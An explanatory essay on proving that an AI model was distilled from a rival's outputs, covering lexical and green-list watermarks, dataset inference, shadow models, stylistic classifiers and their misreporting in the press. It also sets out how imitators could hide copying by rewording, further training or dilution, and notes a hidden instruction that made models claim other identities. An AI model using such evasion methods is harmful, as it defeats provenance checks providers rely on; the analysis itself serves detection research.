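Even with the weakest entangled mark, the owner could claim a copy with 95% confidence in just under 100 queries. That is good for a test that needs only the model's answers, but 95% confidence means wrongly accusing one independent model in 20, and the marks were weakest on the most realistic pictures. Jia and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen trigger can produce false claims. For example, a horizontal line near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7, so an independent model may well call it a 7.

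### Marks in text

A language model's provider can put the mark in the model's answers. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, He, Xu and colleagues (2021) grouped each of several common adjectives with some rare synonyms, then used a secret formula to choose which word in each group the service would always use. Where the model wrote "great", customers might get "outstanding". A copy trained on these answers picks up the same preferences.

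To test a suspect model, the provider collects some of its text and counts how often it uses the secret choice from each group. If each word has two substitutes, the researchers assume an independent model will make the secret choice a third of the time. A copied translation system made it 92% of the time on 200 sentences, which gave a p-value below 10⁻⁸. Its translation score fell by only 0.2 points. The test still worked when marked translations made up only 10% of the training data.

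He et al. argue that a judge can follow this evidence without technical training. But an imitator can also see the odd wording, such as "a outstanding deal of individual variability" in one marked summary.

The statistics are a bigger problem, because a writer's word choices are not independent. The researchers also tried a version that chooses between British and American spellings. Suppose the secret choice for one word is "colour", and a suspect's text contains it 20 times. The formula treats this as 20 separate coincidences, with a p-value of about one in 500,000. But any model that uses British spelling would write "colour" every time, so one that was not a copy would have a one in two chance of matching the secret choice all 20 times. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that tests based on synonyms give unreliable p-values.

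Sander and colleagues used a watermark that spreads over the whole vocabulary. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary forms the "green list". The watermark makes green tokens somewhat more likely. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and the share is noticeably higher in marked text. A model trained on marked text learns a faint preference for green tokens, an effect the researchers call *radioactivity*.

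The trace is too weak to see in a single answer, so the test needs a lot of text. In 600,000 tokens, an independent model should produce about 150,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 335. If a suspected copy's text is 25.5% green, it has 3,000 more green tokens than expected, a difference of almost nine standard deviations.

In the experiments, one of Meta's Llama 2 models wrote 100,000 requests and answers, and the researchers trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The amount of marked text the test needed depended on what the provider had available.

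| Provider can run the rival's weights | Provider has a record of the answers the rival collected | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| No | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Yes | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| No | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

Without the rival's weights, the provider needs about 10,000 queries to the rival's service, which cost little. The last two rows of the table are the most realistic when an imitator hides behind resellers. But several of the accused Chinese companies publish their weights, and Anthropic has presumably kept at least some of the exchanges it attributes to them, so a provider in its position might do better.

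The test can falsely indicate copying if the provider runs it carelessly. Its prompts contain marked text, and any model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt. When the researchers counted these repetitions, models that had never trained on marked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰, which would look like very strong evidence of copying. When the researchers excluded the repetitions and counted each short sequence of tokens only once, the same models got p-values around 0.4 to 0.5, as they should.

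Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, looked for a mark that students learn more easily. Instead of favouring all green tokens equally, their method changes the weight of each token *t* in proportion to

*q*ₜ × (1 − *L*) if the token is green, and −*q*ₜ × *L* if it isn't

where *q*ₜ is the probability that a small stand-in for the student gives the token, and *L* is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. If the stand-in gives "therefore" a probability of 0.5 and "hence" 0.01, and both are green, "therefore" gets 50 times the boost. The method concentrates on words the student was likely to use anyway, which does less harm to the text.

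Xu and colleagues got a p-value of 0.01, against 0.09 for the ordinary green list, with the provider's model equally good at school maths under both methods. That is a clear improvement, but at 0.01 one independent model in 100 would still look like a copy, so the result would work better as support for other evidence than on its own.

The provider has to add all these marks before the copying happens. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) notes that they also work less well on factual answers, because there are fewer ways to word such answers. The same probably applies to much programming and mathematics, which imitators value most.

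### Does the rival find the material familiar?

Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced *dataset inference* in 2021 as a way to test image models for copying without a watermark. A model is usually more confident about examples it trained on than about similar new ones, and a copy inherits some of that extra confidence. The provider therefore tests the suspect model on some of the provider's private training images and on similar images the provider never used for training, then compares the model's confidence on the two sets.

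Suppose a provider tests a suspect model on 50 pictures from the provider's own training set and 50 others, and certainty scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. If the suspect averages 3.1 on the training pictures and 2.4 on the others, the gap of 0.7 is 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. An independent model might average 2.5 and 2.4, a gap of half a standard error. In Maini and colleagues' tests, 50 training pictures were enough for 99% confidence.

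*Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled language models, describes this method as a way to settle ownership without inserting anything. The method assumes that the provider's training data is private. If the provider and the rival trained on the same public pictures, an independently built model will also show signs of having been trained on them. The provider must also show some of its private data to the court or to an expert.

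Copying is harder to prove for large language models, because companies train them on overlapping collections of web text. Xu and colleagues cite surveys finding that most methods for deciding whether a particular text was in a language model's main training data do little better than guessing. But an imitator trains on the provider's answers rather than its private data, so the provider can test the suspect model for signs that it was trained on those answers. When Sander and colleagues tried this without a watermark, it worked well only if the provider had the rival's weights and knew exactly which answers the rival had used.

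Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, propose a way to tell whether a suspect model was trained on a provider's reasoning traces. The provider trains two groups of practice models, known as shadow models, one on its traces and the other only on reference answers to the same kind of problem. It measures how well each model predicts the provider's traces, then checks which group the suspect resembles. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and small Llama models as suspects, the test identified every copy at a significance level of 0.02, meaning it should wrongly flag about one independent model in 50.

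The result is preliminary, and the comparison group may be unrealistic because its models had seen only answers. A real competitor's model has probably been trained on reasoning traces, either from the competitor's own models or from an open-weight one. It might therefore predict the provider's traces better than the comparison models do, and be mistaken for a copy. A convincing test would include practice models trained on other companies' traces.

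### When a model sounds like another

The most widely repeated evidence of copying is a model that identifies itself as another company's. In 2024, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* gave an example of DeepSeek-V3 answering that it was ChatGPT. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a newer DeepSeek model did so in 64% of fresh conversations.

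A model that calls itself ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying. People have posted ChatGPT's replies all over the web since late 2022, so a developer that trains on web pages will collect many examples of an assistant introducing itself as ChatGPT. A careful imitator can also delete such sentences from its training data or teach the model its own name. Tian found that a short hidden instruction made every model in one test claim to be a different one.

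A model's writing style is harder to disguise than its name. The best-known figure comes from Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Bitton and colleagues at the company trained three classifiers to sort text into four families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. They counted a result only when all three agreed. On 200,000 texts from those families, the classifiers wrongly assigned a text to a family about 0.04% of the time. The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to four models from outside the families.

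| Model | Classed as OpenAI | Classed as Llama | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | – | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 8.8% | 65% |
| phi-4 | under 1% | under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper describes the R1 result as a strong stylistic similarity that "raises questions regarding its causes". Copyleaks (2025) went further in a press release on 3 March 2025, calling the result a sign of "possible reliance" on OpenAI's model in training. The company also suggested that, if DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission, its claims of low costs might have misled investors and contributed to Nvidia's record one-day loss.

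The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Windows Central's *Did DeepSeek train its AI model using OpenAI's copyrighted content?* reported that the classifiers had unanimously judged DeepSeek's outputs to come from OpenAI's models, although they had disagreed on a quarter of the texts. Rapacke Law Group's *Chinese Tech Firms Accused of Using Deepseek Distillation* then wrongly credited the finding to OpenAI and described the answers as "74.2% similar in writing style to ChatGPT's". The original figure is the share of texts that the classifiers put in OpenAI's category, not a measure of how similar any text was.

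The classifiers' low error rate doesn't help prove copying either, because it applies only to the four model families they were trained on. For text from any other source, the correct result is no agreement among the classifiers, and nobody had measured how often independent models get that result. The classifiers attributed text from Mixtral, a model made by the French company Mistral, to OpenAI a quarter of the time.

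The phi-4 result is the clearest sign that the test can't detect distillation. Copyleaks said that the 99.3% disagreement confirmed the model's "independent training". But phi-4's developers at Microsoft (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) name OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, and explain that machine-generated text made up most of its training data.

*A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found instead that DeepSeek's writing was closest to Gemini's and Claude's. The two studies used different texts and measures, so neither refutes the other, but a result that changes so easily is a poor basis for accusing a company of copying.

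Tian found that a model's style also depends on the conversation it is in. The study covered resellers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one partway through a conversation. A classifier recognised DeepSeek 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet, because DeepSeek imitated Claude's earlier replies. Testing a suspected copy with conversations full of ChatGPT's text could therefore make it sound like ChatGPT even if it is not a copy.

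Genuine models can fail such tests too. Some tests ask a model to pick random numbers, because each model picks certain numbers more often than others, but this pattern shifts in long conversations. A test that used fresh conversations as its baseline wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of long ones and Google's Gemma in all of them. Tian got better results by asking the genuine model to continue the same conversation several times and checking whether the suspect reply stood out. After four replies, this method caught 81% of cases where another model had been substituted and wrongly flagged 5.6% of cases where none had.

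That method identifies which model is answering, but not which model it learned from. It could still help check Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, because anyone with enough computing power could download the Kimi model and compare its replies with those from Moonshot's service.

### Hiding a copy and accusing an innocent model

An imitator who expects a test can weaken it in several ways, such as having another model reword the answers before training on them. Sander and colleagues suggest that this might remove a watermark. In Jiang's experiment, heavy rewording did not make the copy worse at maths, so the imitator might lose little except the cost of the computing.

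More training also helps to hide the source. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models could learn to generate watermarked text but lost the ability after further training on ordinary text. Sander and colleagues, using a more sensitive test, still found strong evidence of the watermark in a model trained on 10% watermarked data and then on human-written conversations. The further training raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

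Mixing in other data may be the simplest way to avoid detection. On Lambert's estimates, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would make up only 1–2% of a large model's sample answers. Without a record of the answers, the green-list test needed a share of 5% or 10% to detect copying. An imitator who uses the provider's model only to score its own model's attempts would leave even less evidence, because the imitator's model trains on its own words.

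An innocent developer could also fail a watermark test, because the test can show that marked text was in the training data but not how it got there. The developer may have collected chatbot answers from public websites, or paid annotators who quietly used ChatGPT. It may also have trained on answers from another model that was itself a copy. For example, if Kimi had learned a mark from Claude, Thinking Machines' Inkling might pick up a trace of it from Kimi's answers, even if Thinking Machines had never queried Claude. Someone could also train a model to imitate a provider's watermark and fill public websites with that model's text.

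A provider could make these explanations less plausible by using a separate secret key for accounts it suspects. If a rival's model later favoured the green tokens for that key, public web text would be an unlikely source, because hardly anyone else would have received answers marked that way. The provider would have to choose the accounts before the rival had finished collecting answers, and the rival could still reword them. Resellers would also make the answers harder to trace by mixing customers' queries and selling saved conversations.
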